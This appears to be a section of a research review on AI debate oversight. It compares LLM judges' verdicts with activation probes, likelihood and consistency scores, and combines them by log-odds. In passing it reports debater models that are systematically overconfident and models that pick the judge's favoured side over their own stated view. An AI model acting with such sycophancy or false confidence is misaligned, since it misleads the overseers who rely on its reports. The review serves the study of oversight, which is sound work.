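Both probes beat the one-order verdict on every benchmark, but that verdict is a weak baseline because an overseer can average the two orders without labels or access to activations. Against the averaged verdict, the logit-lens probe gains 30 points on LLMBar and 16 on RewardBench 2. It gains about 5 on the next two benchmarks and almost nothing on the rest, and it does slightly worse on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF.

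The logit-lens probe gains most over the one-order verdict on the benchmarks where length best predicts the label. Across the eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between surface-confound score and the probe's gain is 0.90. The sample is small, but the correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out, and scores from one run predicted the gains in a second run. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest reading the activations when the score is about 0.75 or higher. They call this a rule of thumb, and the data barely constrain it because no benchmark scores between 0.62 and 0.77. A threshold of 0.65 would have sorted these eight the same way.

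Another weakness is that the score depends only on the labels and the lengths of the answers. If the longer argument is usually correct and the judge prefers long arguments, the score would be high even though the judge would do well and a probe would have few errors to correct. An overseer should therefore also check whether the judge prefers longer or shorter arguments.

The score saves the work of collecting activations where they are unlikely to help. For example, if the pumping station's overseers found that length predicted the right answer in only 55% of past debates, under the rule of thumb they would keep the order-averaged verdict, which favours A by 12 votes to 4. The score doesn't save much labelling, because anyone with enough labelled cases to compute it can use them to fit the probe and measure its gain directly.

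### How often the probe wins a conflict

An overseer who faces a disagreement wants to know how often the probe is right in those cases, which differs from its accuracy overall. Let $p$ be the probe's accuracy, $v$ the verdict's accuracy and $d$ the share of cases in which they disagree. With only two answers, exactly one of the two signals is right in each disagreement. The cases where only the probe is right and the cases where only the verdict is right add up to $d$, and the difference between them is $p-v$. So

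$$P(\text{probe right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-v}{2d}$$

On adversarial LLMBar, the activation probe's accuracy ($p$) is 0.846 and the verdict's ($v$) is 0.456. Two signals with those accuracies can disagree on at most 69.8% of pairs, so the probe must be right in at least 78% of the disagreements. The same calculation gives at least 62% on the length-balanced pairs.

On Chatbot Arena, the probe's accuracy is 0.631 and the verdict's is 0.616. If the two disagreed on 30% of pairs (an invented figure), the probe would be right in 52.5% of the conflicts, so overriding the verdict would be little better than tossing a coin. Trusting the more accurate signal therefore helps much in a single case only when the gap in accuracy is large.

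### Decoding, influence and use

An accurate probe shows that the human label can be decoded from the judge's activations, but not that the activations influence the verdict or that the judge used the decoded information. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested influence in 41 of the judges. They ran a pair with the answers swapped, copied the activations from one layer of that run into the original run, and checked whether the verdict changed. The earliest layer at which copying flipped most verdicts was a median of 58% of the way through the model, while the logit lens couldn't read the final verdict until about 91% of the way through. Activations in the middle layers therefore affect the verdict well before the logit lens can read it.

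Those layers also carry bias. Switching off a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between words, cut the judges' position bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. The researchers also found a direction in the activations corresponding to length, and removing it eliminated the bias towards longer answers. However, agreement with human labels didn't improve.

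These interventions show that activations affect the verdict, but the information that changes the verdict may not be the information the probe detects. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether judges use that information. They fitted probes to judges, then prevented each judge from writing anything along the probe's direction at any layer. If the judges had relied on that direction, their verdicts should have become worse. The verdicts' F1 scores changed by at most 0.03, which Maiya and colleagues regard as evidence that the judges did not use it.

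They offer two explanations. First, activations have thousands of dimensions, so many directions might separate good answers from bad, and removing one leaves the others. Second, the probe read the activations at a word that already stated an answer, so it may have picked up how a model assesses an answer it is given, which could differ from how it chooses one.

If only accuracy matters, a probe that is right more often than the judge is worth following whether or not the judge used the same information, as Mukherjee and Sitaram point out. Whether the judge used it matters more when someone has to explain the decision. If the judge never used the probe's direction, it is misleading to say that the output "lost" the right answer. The probe is then a new classifier, made from the judge's features and people's labels, and the only reason to trust it is its record on similar data.

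The choice of labels also affects what an overseer can claim. *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (2023) distinguishes preference probes trained on human labels from those trained on the model's own choices, and recommends the second kind for studying the model. An overseer who wants the correct answer needs the first kind, but shouldn't present that probe's output as the judge's private opinion.

### Scoring one answer at a time

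Mukherjee and Sitaram predicted that probes would give no advantage when a judge scores a single answer against a rubric, because the judge can't favor one answer over another for being longer or coming first. They tested this on two sets of human-graded answers in Indian languages, and neither the probe nor the best single layer did better than the judge's stated score.

An earlier result appears to conflict with this. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, improved single-answer scoring by reading the judge's layers, usually without training a probe at all. They begin with two answers that both receive a 7 from the judge, although human graders gave one a 7 and the other a 5. The judge's probabilities for the other scores differ a lot between the two answers, and reporting only the likeliest score hides that. Their method computes a raw value $z_l[s]$ for each score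 $s$ at each layer $l$, adds the layers together with weights $w_l$, and takes the average score:

$$z[s] = \sum_l w_l\, z_l[s], \qquad \text{score} = \sum_s s \cdot \frac{e^{z[s]}}{\sum_{s'} e^{z[s']}}$$

The layers can be weighted equally. On the BiGGen benchmark, the stated scores of Llama 3.1 8B had a rank correlation of 0.273 with human scores. Averaging over the final layer's probabilities raised the correlation to 0.352, and including all the layers with equal weights raised it to 0.475.

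Mukherjee and Sitaram attribute the difference to where the error enters. They expect internal signals to help whenever the output stage causes the mistake, for example through a bias towards length or a poor conversion of probabilities into a score. Lai and colleagues repaired the conversion error, which can occur even when there is only one answer to judge.

That explanation is reasonable, but the two rubric tests are a weak check on it. The judges' stated scores in those tests had almost no correlation with human scores (−0.006 on one set and 0.013 on the other), while the judges used by Lai and colleagues started with average correlations between 0.26 and 0.52. If the judges in the rubric tests couldn't assess the answers, there was nothing in their activations to recover, and a probe would have failed whether or not the explanation is right. Each set also had only 80 graded answers,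 which is not many for training a probe.

Debate judges often write out their reasons, and doing so before scoring may let the output include some of the information that a quick score leaves out. When Lai and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B reason before it scored, the gain on BiGGen over the final-layer average shrank from 0.12 to 0.04 with equal weights, and on another benchmark the gain disappeared.

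In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) also found that a probe's advantage depends on how good the judge's output already is. They had judges rate answers separately, then measured how often the preferred answer in a pair got the higher rating. With Qwen3 14B, ordinary ratings picked the preferred answer 74% of the time, a probability-weighted average 64%, and a probe 78%. With Phi-4, whose probabilities were more reliable, the weighted average reached 80% and the probe did no better.

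Girrbach and colleagues' probes were worse than Phi-4's ordinary ratings at measuring how good an answer was. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.59 with the reference scores, compared with 0.46–0.47 for the probes. The researchers suspect that training on better-or-worse labels pushes a probe's output towards the extremes. The valve probe was also trained on such labels, so its 0.20 is better evidence that B is ahead than that A has exactly a one-in-five chance.

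Debate relies on judges weaker than the debaters, and the findings on weak models favour probes. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that small models that write poorly still have rich information about quality in their activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that probes raised the accuracy of the weakest quarter of their judges from 50% to 65%.

### New judges and new data

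Overseers would save a lot of work if they could train a probe once and use it on any judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a logit-lens probe on 49 judges and applied it to the fiftieth, with no labels from that judge. On LLMBar, the probe beat the new judge's verdicts by 7.7 points on average and helped 78% of the judges. It was worse than the verdicts by 0.7 points on JudgeBench and 3.1 points on RewardBench 2.

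A combined version that also used answer length gained about 32 points on LLMBar. The researchers don't count this gain as evidence about activations, because answer length is almost enough to predict the label there.

Transferring a probe to a different benchmark was harder. A probe trained on LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2 did 29 points worse. When the researchers held out each benchmark in turn, the transferred probe beat the verdict on only one of the eight. Pooling data from several benchmarks produced a gain of about 3 points on a new benchmark.

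Maiya and colleagues had more success with a different kind of probe. They gave the judge the same comparison twice, ending once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. This should largely cancel whatever the two prompts share, including the topic and the texts of both answers. They fitted a logistic regression to the differences when they had labels, and otherwise took the direction along which the differences vary most, assuming it separates right choices from wrong ones.

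The unlabelled version transferred well between six datasets on writing quality and common sense. With Llama 3.1 70B, its F1 score on new datasets was between 0.70 and 0.99, and it usually matched or beat the labelled version. This may be because training with labels fits a probe too closely to the details of one task. But the overseer still has to work out which end of the direction means "better", and the method fails if something else, such as style, varies more than quality.

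Girrbach and colleagues avoided preference labels in another way, by training probes to tell the answers of strong models from those of weak ones. On average, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained on labelled preferences. This shortcut looks risky for debate because both debaters are usually copies of one model, so a probe that has learned to recognise a stronger writer would have nothing relevant to detect.

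### Using the probe to abstain

An overseer can also use a probe to judge when to make no decision. Mukherjee and Sitaram measured a probe's confidence by how far its output was from 0.5, and a verdict's confidence by the margin between the judge's two probabilities. They ranked the cases by each measure and calculated accuracy on the most confident cases, for every possible share of the total. The area under the curve of accuracy against share is roughly the average of those accuracies.

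On LLMBar the area was 0.822 with the probe's confidence and 0.431 with the verdict's. The verdict's area was below its overall accuracy, so the judges tended to be wrong more often when they were more confident, and an overseer who kept only the confident verdicts would have lowered accuracy. On RewardBench 2 the area was 0.921 with the probe's confidence and 0.744 with the verdict's. The probe's advantage was smaller on datasets where length was less informative, and on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF the verdict's confidence worked slightly better.

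The researchers also simulated a policy that decides cases automatically only if it can keep at least 90% of those decisions correct, and sends the rest to a person. It decided every case on RewardBench 2 and 88% on the easy part of RewardBench, but none on the hard, subjective benchmarks. A probe doesn't need to be as reliable for this use as it does for overriding verdicts. If the valve probe is wrong, sending the case to an engineer wastes some of the engineer's time, while overriding the verdict records the wrong valve. Other researchers have built activation-based detectors for biased verdicts.

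### What else the labels could buy

A probe needs labelled cases, which an overseer could use in other ways. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared several options with 256 labels each. Across six judges and four benchmarks, the probe averaged 68.2%, compared with 61.7% for telling the judge to ignore length and position and 58.1% for a majority vote over five samples. The probe's advantage came entirely from two of the benchmarks, LLMBar and RewardBench 2.

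Training the judge often worked better than probing it. With the same number of labels, LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone, averaged 72.4% over three benchmarks, while the probe averaged 63.4%. On LLMBar, LoRA scored 88.1% and the probe 77.4%. The probe did beat a full fine-tune of one 24-billion-parameter judge, by 75.3% to 65.9%, but the researchers used default settings for that fine-tune and don't claim that probes beat a well-tuned one.

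This weakens the case for overriding the verdict. If overseers have enough labels to trust a probe, they may be able to train a better judge and keep following its verdicts. The probe still has practical advantages. For the 24-billion-parameter judge, it needed only 41 learned numbers and left the model's other abilities unchanged, whereas full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on safety comparisons from 71.6% to 56.9%.

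The choice between the verdict and the activations matters more when it determines training labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained small models on LLMBar preferences labelled by the verdict, by the probe or by people. On a test set of only 80 pairs, the smallest model matched human preferences 46.3% of the time with verdict labels, 78.7% with probe labels and 82.5% with human labels. On RewardBench 2, where verdict labels already worked well, probe labels added at most about 3 points. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) applies the same idea to pretrained models, using probes to extend a limited set of preference labels to more training data.

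### From answer pairs to debates

None of these experiments involved a debate, and most used labels for what people prefer, which Mukherjee and Sitaram concede are not ground truth. The common-sense datasets used by Maiya and colleagues partly address this because they have correct answers. One asks which of two endings fits a short story, and probes trained without labels on other datasets reached F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on it. But a model can probably work out the right ending from the text it sees, while a debate judge often can't work out the answer alone, which is why the overseers are holding a debate. The judges on LLMBar also had the ability they needed, since they scored 89% on easy pairs. The valve judge may not have it, because it never read the log.

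The inputs also differ, because benchmark answers are fixed, while debaters write to win and can respond to each other. Debate rules also change which surface cues are available. A limit on turn length, like the one Michael and colleagues set, would remove much of the variation in length and with it the condition under which probes helped most. A debater might then win through a confident tone or a well-placed quotation, and a score based only on length would miss both. Mukherjee and Sitaram acknowledge that their score captures only one source of error, but their stated limitations don't address text written to persuade the judge.

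Maiya and colleagues raise a related concern about wording, citing studies in which a phrase such as "You are a smart professor" in the prompt significantly affected how well probes worked. Several speeches full of appeals to expertise might also affect them, although none of these studies tested this.

Getting labels that match the data may be the hardest problem in practice. Mukherjee and Sitaram say that a probe needs labelled examples from the data it will judge. They consider this manageable because people usually know their evaluation set in advance, but overseers of debates may not. Overseers want help with questions that are hard to check, and those questions have the fewest labels.

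They could train the probe on easier cases and hope it works on harder ones. The closest test is again by Maiya and colleagues, who trained probes only on the ordinary parts of LLMBar and then applied them to the adversarial parts. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probes became less accurate, but they lost significantly less accuracy than the verdicts did on all but one of those parts. This is better evidence for debate than the 84.6% above, because these probes had no adversarial examples to learn from. However, the answers in LLMBar are fixed, while debaters in training change their arguments as they learn what wins, so a probe trained on earlier debates may not work on later ones. Keeping the valve probe up to date would require an engineer to read another 40-page log for every new debate in the training set.

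## The case for using likelihood and consistency

The overseers of the valve debate could compute a likelihood or consistency score on their first debate, because neither score requires training on labelled examples. Both also need less access to the model than a probe does. Likelihood needs the model's token probabilities and consistency needs only its answers, so *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) counts both among the methods that work on models available only through an API.

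People who use these scores expect a model that has learned the correct answer to give it a high probability and produce it again when the question is repeated, and they expect the answers to vary if it hasn't. If that expectation is right, the third model's higher scores for B are a reason to doubt the verdict for A. But high scores don't prove that the model has learned the correct answer, because they can have other causes.

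### Computing the scores

In the valve debate, the third model doesn't write an answer. The overseers give it the question and the two quoted log entries, add each candidate answer in turn, and read off the log-probability of every token. The invented means from earlier could break down like this:

| Answer | "The" | "inlet" or "relief" | "valve" | "failed" | "first" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
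| The inlet valve failed first | −0.2 | −2.6 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| The relief valve failed first | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

Most of the gap comes from one word. Dividing by length makes no difference here because both answers have five tokens. When lengths differ, dividing by length can be exploited, because padding an answer with predictable words raises its mean score.

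For consistency, the judge picked A in 12 of 16 runs, an agreement rate of 0.75. Some researchers use entropy instead:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of runs that gave answer $c$. Here $H$ is 0.56, on a scale from 0 for complete agreement to 0.69 for an even split between two answers. When answers are whole sentences, they rarely match word for word, so *semantic entropy* first groups the ones that mean the same thing. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) samples five answers per question and puts two in the same group if a second model finds that each implies the other.

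Rerunning the judge rarely produces a result that disagrees with its verdict, because the most common answer over many runs is usually its first answer. Reruns can show that the verdict is shaky, as the drop from 7 of 8 to 5 of 8 does in the valve case. A consistency score that favours B would normally have to come from another model.

### Choosing among several models' answers

*Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems* (Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues, 2025) used likelihood to settle disagreements among three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B). The models answer a question, read one another's answers, and can revise their own over three rounds, with no judge or assigned sides. If they still disagree, the usual rule is to take a majority vote and break ties at random.

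Picking the answer whose author was most confident would be unfair, because some models give high probabilities to nearly everything they write. Agrawal and colleagues therefore have every model score every answer, then average:

$$\text{Score}(Y) = \frac{\mu_1(Y) + \mu_2(Y) + \dots + \mu_N(Y)}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of models, and $\mu_i(Y)$ is the mean log-probability that model $i$ gives to the tokens of answer $Y$ after reading the question and the earlier responses. The averaging step, which the paper calls calibration, puts all the answers on the same scale. Calibration usually means matching scores to how often answers are right, which this step doesn't do. Suppose two more models scored valve answer A at −0.8 and −0.7, and B at −0.7 and −0.8. The averages would then be −0.8 for A and −0.7 for B, so B would still lead, but by less.

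The scoring takes little compute because the models generate nothing new, and three models need only nine passes over existing text. The table shows accuracy in percent. The ceiling is the paper's upper bound for choosing among the available answers.

| Task | Setting | Random tie-breaking | Likelihood tie-breaking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Three rounds | 81.0 | 84.9 | 90.0 |
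| MMLU, six subjects | Three rounds | 56.5 | 59.0 | 75.9 |
| MMLU, six subjects | One answer each | 54.5 | 57.9 | 72.2 |
| ARC (school science) | One answer each | 83.9 | 89.0 | 94.6 |

The gains are about 4 points on GSM8K, 3 on MMLU and 5 on ARC. On GSM8K, a majority vote over nine answers from Qwen alone, using the same number of model calls as the debate, scored 82.6%. The three-model debate was therefore worse than the best single model until likelihood was used to break ties. Entropy and two other measures of confidence did almost as well as likelihood, so the choice of measure seems to matter little.

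With one answer per model on GSM8K, using likelihood to break ties raised accuracy from 47.9% to 70.0%, which is exactly the ceiling for any method that chooses among those answers. Applying the score to every question, not only to ties, raised accuracy to 71.0%. That should be impossible, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from different questions.

Agrawal and colleagues recommend the score only when no clear majority emerges, because they think models are very unlikely to all give the same wrong answer. Using it on every question gained 0.15 points in the GSM8K debates and lost half a point on ARC. Their results therefore support using likelihood when nothing else separates the answers, for instance if the valve judge had split 8 to 8, but give little support for overturning a verdict of 12 to 4.

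### Treating the most consistent answer as the truth

In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used agreement among debaters to decide whose argument should have the most influence. Ten copies of a model each solve a problem, read the others' solutions in a set order, and answer again. Solutions later in the order have more influence. When they used the known answers to place correct solutions last, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a logical-deduction task rose from 41.2% to 64.0%.

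Outside an experiment, nobody knows which solutions are correct, so the method substitutes the one that agrees most with the rest:

$$\text{Consistency}(i) = \sum_{k \neq i} \Pr(V_i = V_k)$$

where $V_i$ is agent $i$'s current answer. If six agents answer C, three answer D and one answers E, their scores are 5, 2 and 0, and one of the agents that answered C goes last.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on three tasks. On average across the 27 combinations, placing correct solutions last gained 7.8 points over ordinary debate, and placing the most consistent solution last gained 2.3, about 30% as much. A majority vote over independent answers, with no debate, scored higher than the consistency method in five of the 27 combinations. In one of these, Qwen2.5-3B on logical deduction, the vote scored 54.0% and the consistency method 50.0%.

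The method is also risky because being last helps a wrong answer as much as a right one. In tests on three questions, the researchers listed 40 correct solutions and then added incorrect ones after them. About 20 incorrect ones were enough to change the outcome half the time. If most agents share a mistake, putting their answer last makes the mistake harder to correct.

It's also unclear how to apply the formula to a debate with assigned sides. Debaters A and B always disagree because the rules require it, so each would score zero.

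### Confidence when models argue

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, studied when to trust a model's revised answer. Two models answer a question, exchange reasoning once, and answer again. The confidence in each answer comes either from token probabilities or from asking the model to rate its certainty. A model's second answer replaces its first only if the log-odds of its confidence rose by more than a learned threshold.

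If the two models then disagree, the final answer is the more confident model's, and the difference in log-odds gives the confidence in it. Suppose one model answers A with confidence 0.8 and the other answers B with 0.6. Their log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and the difference of 0.98 corresponds to a confidence of 0.73 in A. This calculation assumes that the models have independent evidence, but they have just read each other's reasoning, so Elahi and colleagues multiply the difference by a discount fitted to labelled data. The median discount was 0.65, which would lower the confidence in A from 0.73 to 0.65.

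The experiments covered 30 pairs of models on five benchmarks. Ordinary debate lowered F1 by 3.3 to 8.2 points on four benchmarks, including reading comprehension and hate-speech detection, and raised it by 4.4 points on the fifth, which used college-level exam questions. With the threshold and the log-odds rule, changes in F1 ranged from −0.9 to +3.4 points. The resulting confidence scores also separated correct answers from errors better, whether they came from token probabilities or self-reports.

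This is good evidence that confidence contains useful information when models argue. But the method loses the advantage of working without labels, because it uses labelled cases to fit the thresholds, the discount and the conversion from raw scores to probabilities. The prompts also asked the models to cooperate, and neither model had to defend an assigned answer.

Without that fitting, stated confidence predicts correctness much less well. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a model's confidence after a round of debate correlated at 0.69 with its earlier confidence and only 0.10 with being correct. Answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those between 0.6 and 0.7. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Ministral model averaged 98.1% confidence on difficult arithmetic problems but only 14.4% accuracy. Debate also narrowed the gap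 in confidence between right and wrong answers, which made confidence less useful for breaking ties.

Researchers have tried to correct inaccuracies in models' stated confidence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to state their confidence accurately and to take other models' confidence into account. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes ReConcile, a system that rescales each model's stated confidence before using it to weight that model's vote.

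A judge's token probabilities can be unreliable too. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident when its probability came from the tokens "A" and "B". The researchers expected the base version of GPT-4 to be better calibrated, but it was so biased towards the first position that it always chose A.

### *The Confident Liar*

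In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati and colleagues asked whether a debater's token probabilities are higher when its reasoning is better. One agent, the Constructor, builds a case. Another, the Auditor, looks for errors and gaps in that case and must support any objection with its own evidence. The researchers designed the method for essay scoring, mathematics and factual questions, but tested it only on essay scoring. In those debates, the Constructor argued that an essay deserved a score in a certain range, and the Auditor challenged its reading of the essay.

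GPT-4o-mini played both roles. A GPT-5-mini judge graded each speech from 1 to 3 on each of three criteria: how well it followed its instructions, justified its claims and cited specific evidence. The total ranged from 3 to 9, but became 0 if the judge found a critical failure, such as invented evidence or a major contradiction. This judge didn't decide which agent was right about the essay, so its scores are not a verdict of the kind used in the valve debate.

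The researchers summarised the log-probabilities for whole speeches and for windows at the beginning and end. The summaries included the mean, the spread, and the slope, which shows whether confidence rises or falls during the speech. For both agents, token probability started high, fell sharply within the first 50 tokens, then levelled off before becoming erratic after about 550. In the level stretch, the Constructor's tokens were about 0.05 more probable than the Auditor's.

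| What the judge assessed | Constructor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (rank correlation with confidence) | 0.384 | 0.170 |
| Justification (rank correlation) | 0.319 | 0.231 |
| Evidence (rank correlation) | 0.289 | 0.103 |
| Total score (rank correlation) | 0.350 | 0.202 |
| Mean of the four correlations | 0.335 | 0.177 |
| Critical failure (AUROC) | 0.804 | 0.634 |

A mean correlation of 0.335 is modest, and confident speeches often received poor grades. The confidence measure looks more useful for detecting critical failures. Given one Constructor speech with a critical failure and one without, it would rank them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with about 63% for Auditor speeches.

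These figures are probably too high. For each result, Keramati and colleagues tried many summaries of the log-probabilities and reported the strongest, averaged over two sets of essays. The best of many measures will look good partly by chance, so an overseer who had to choose one in advance should expect weaker results. The results also cover only one task, one family of models and one judge. They compare confidence with the judge's grades but don't test whether it tracks the correctness of the final essay score.

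Keramati and colleagues suggest that the Auditor's tokens are less probable because a critic can choose from many objections, while a supportive argument follows a more predictable path. Comparing the two debaters' raw likelihoods would therefore favour the one building a case. An overseer could correct for this by comparing critics only with other critics, but that wouldn't make the score more informative about critics, because the Auditor's correlations already come from comparing its speeches with one another. This weakness matters for debate because Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all of the benefit in their successful pairs came from the critic's opening.

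The paper describes three kinds of divergence between the signals, which need different explanations. High confidence with poor reasoning may indicate hallucination or overconfidence. If good reasoning leads to a wrong answer, the agent that read the debate and wrote the answer may have used the arguments badly. Correct answers can also have low confidence, so a low likelihood alone isn't enough to reject an answer.

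Keramati and colleagues don't report how often any of these occurs, so nobody can estimate from their work how many debates a divergence rule would flag or how many of the flagged debates would contain an error. During a live debate, an overseer could detect only high confidence with poor reasoning, because detecting the other two kinds requires knowing the correct answer.

### Likely wording

A model may find a sentence probable because its wording is common, which may be true of "relief valve failed". Elahi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the answer's log-probability when the model sees an input with no content:

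$$C = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{empty input})$$

Suppose the third model, given an empty input, gives the inlet sentence a mean of −1.2 and the relief sentence −0.7. The corrected scores are $-0.9+1.2=0.3$ for A and $-0.6+0.7=0.1$ for B. The question and log entries raised the probability of A's answer more than that of B's. The corrected score therefore agrees with the verdict, and the apparent conflict was due to wording.

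The correction can also remove real information. If relief valves fail more often than inlet valves, that is a reason to lean towards B, and it may partly explain why the relief sentence is more common. Subtracting the starting probability discards that evidence.

A correct answer can also look uncertain because its probability is split among several phrasings. Semantic entropy addresses this by counting phrasings with the same meaning as one answer, but it doesn't help when they all express the same false claim.

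### Shared mistakes

A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it confidently. *The Confidence Manifold* tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Average entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, and this difference was too small to separate them reliably. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for trained probes.

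*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) summarises findings that semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.88 when they varied from one sample to the next, but only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. Larger models made at least as many of these repeated errors as smaller ones. It also reports that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed.

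An overseer could respond by asking models from different companies, which should have fewer mistakes in common. This probably helps, but *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that confident errors recur across providers, contrary to the assumption that led Agrawal and colleagues to trust a majority. The paper also describes a study of business and finance questions in which model judges without a reference answer agreed with experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves. Debate is meant for questions that judges can't answer themselves, so agreement among judges may be least informative where overseers need it most.

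A more consistent model also doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared models on known medical errors and found that, after accounting for medical knowledge, the more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to those errors. Within a single model, consistency on a topic didn't predict vulnerability to errors on that topic. An overseer therefore shouldn't pick a judge for its consistency alone.

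Another option is to measure inconsistency inside the model. *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025), which involves no debaters despite its name, used the logit lens to read a preference for "True" or "False" from each layer at several tokens, then measured how much those preferences varied. Across six datasets, the variance alone detected false answers with an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.65 for semantic entropy. The method needs only a single pass and no training, but it requires access to activations. On TruthfulQA it scored only 0.54, so this measure did poorly on common misconceptions too.

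### Assigned sides

A debater's confidence also depends on the side it has to defend. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports on 60 policy debates among ten models with assigned sides. After each speech, the models privately bet on their chance of winning. The average bet was 73% after the opening and 83% after the final speech. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with bets above 75%, although only one could win.

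Even when each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet rose from 50% to 57%. These bets measure expectations of winning, not token probabilities, so they are only indirect evidence about likelihood scores. But they suggest that a debater's high confidence is weak evidence for the side it was assigned.

Overseers can avoid this problem by measuring a model's view before assigning it a side, as Carro and colleagues did by repeating and paraphrasing questions. They found that models were more persuasive when arguing for positions they had said they believed. Yet in direct comparisons, another model rated the arguments against those beliefs as better written, particularly for clarity and relevance. An overseer who scored only the speeches could therefore mistake which side the debater believed.

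When Carro and colleagues described the judge's opinions to models and asked which side they preferred to defend, the models tended to choose the judge's side over their own earlier view. Overseers should therefore ask a model what the answer is without mentioning a debate or a judge. The experiment used subjective questions with no correct answer, so it can't show how often the models' earlier views are right.

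In the valve case, both debaters could be copies of one model. Before assigning sides, the overseers could give that model the whole 40-page log and ask it 16 times, in different words, which valve failed first. If it answered "relief" 15 times, the result would be more relevant than the third model's likelihood score, because it would draw on the full log and wouldn't depend on either debater's speeches. The model could still misread the 13:40 entry the same way every time, treating a routine adjustment as a failure. Debater A raised that objection in the debate, and 15 matching answers wouldn't show whether the objection was right.

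## Combining the signals into one score

An overseer can use both the verdict and the internal signal by adding their log-odds. In the valve debate, the verdict gives A log-odds of +0.85 and the judge's probe gives A −1.39. The sum is −0.54, or a probability of 0.37 for A, so the overseers would record B with 63% confidence. That figure is right only if both readings are calibrated and the judge and its probe make mistakes independently. Independence is doubtful here because the probe reads the judge's own activations.

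### The log-odds rule

The rule for adding signals follows from Bayes' theorem. Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the signals about a debate. Errors are independent if, once we fix the correct answer, a mistake in one signal makes a mistake in another no more likely. The probabilities of the signals then multiply, so their logarithms add:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid s_1,\dots,s_n)}{P(B\mid s_1,\dots,s_n)}=\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P(s_i\mid A)}{P(s_i\mid B)}$$

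The term before the sum is the prior, which represents what the overseer believed before seeing any signal. It is zero when both answers start out equally likely, for example when the experimenters flip a coin to decide which debater gets the correct one.

Now take a signal that only names a side and is right with probability $p_i$ whichever side is correct. It adds $w_i$ to the total if it names A and subtracts $w_i$ if it names B, where

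$$w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A signal's weight is the natural log of its odds of being right, which is 0 for a signal that is right half the time, 1.39 for one that is right 80% of the time, and 2.94 for one that is right 95% of the time. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this weighting rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule is more accurate for independent voters whose accuracy is known. Statisticians call it naive Bayes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same weights for combining language models.

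A signal that is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight. For the judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested, the verdict's weight would be about −0.18 on adversarial LLMBar pairs and about +2.09 on easy ones. On the adversarial pairs, a verdict would therefore count slightly against the answer the judge chose. Because the weight can vary this much, an overseer needs to measure a signal's accuracy on cases like the one in question.

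Some signals give probabilities that already include the prior, so adding their log-odds counts the prior more than once. Suppose 74% of proposed solutions are correct and two useless signals both read 0.74 for every solution. Adding their log-odds gives a probability of 0.89, when it should still be 0.74. The overseer can fix this by subtracting the prior log-odds once for each signal beyond the first.

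### Two votes are no better than one

Suppose the verdict is right 80% of the time and the probe 75% of the time, their errors are independent, and each only names a side. In 100 debates, the expected results are:

| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict right** | 60 | 20 |
| **Verdict wrong** | 15 | 5 |

The signals disagree in 35 of the 100 debates, and the verdict is right in 20 of those 35, or 57.1%. The weights give the same figure, since $1.39-1.10=0.29$ and log-odds of 0.29 correspond to a probability of 0.571. An overseer who applies the rule will therefore side with the verdict in every disagreement and be right in 80 of the 100 debates, the same as without the probe.

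The same is true of any two signals that only indicate a side and are both better than chance. The more accurate one has the larger weight, so the other can never change the decision.

With the probe, the overseer can still better judge how much to trust each verdict. The verdict is right in 92.3% of the debates where the probe agrees with it and 57.1% of those where it doesn't. Without the probe, the overseer would have to assume 80% for every debate. The probe therefore helps the overseer choose which debates to check, but not decide which argument is correct.

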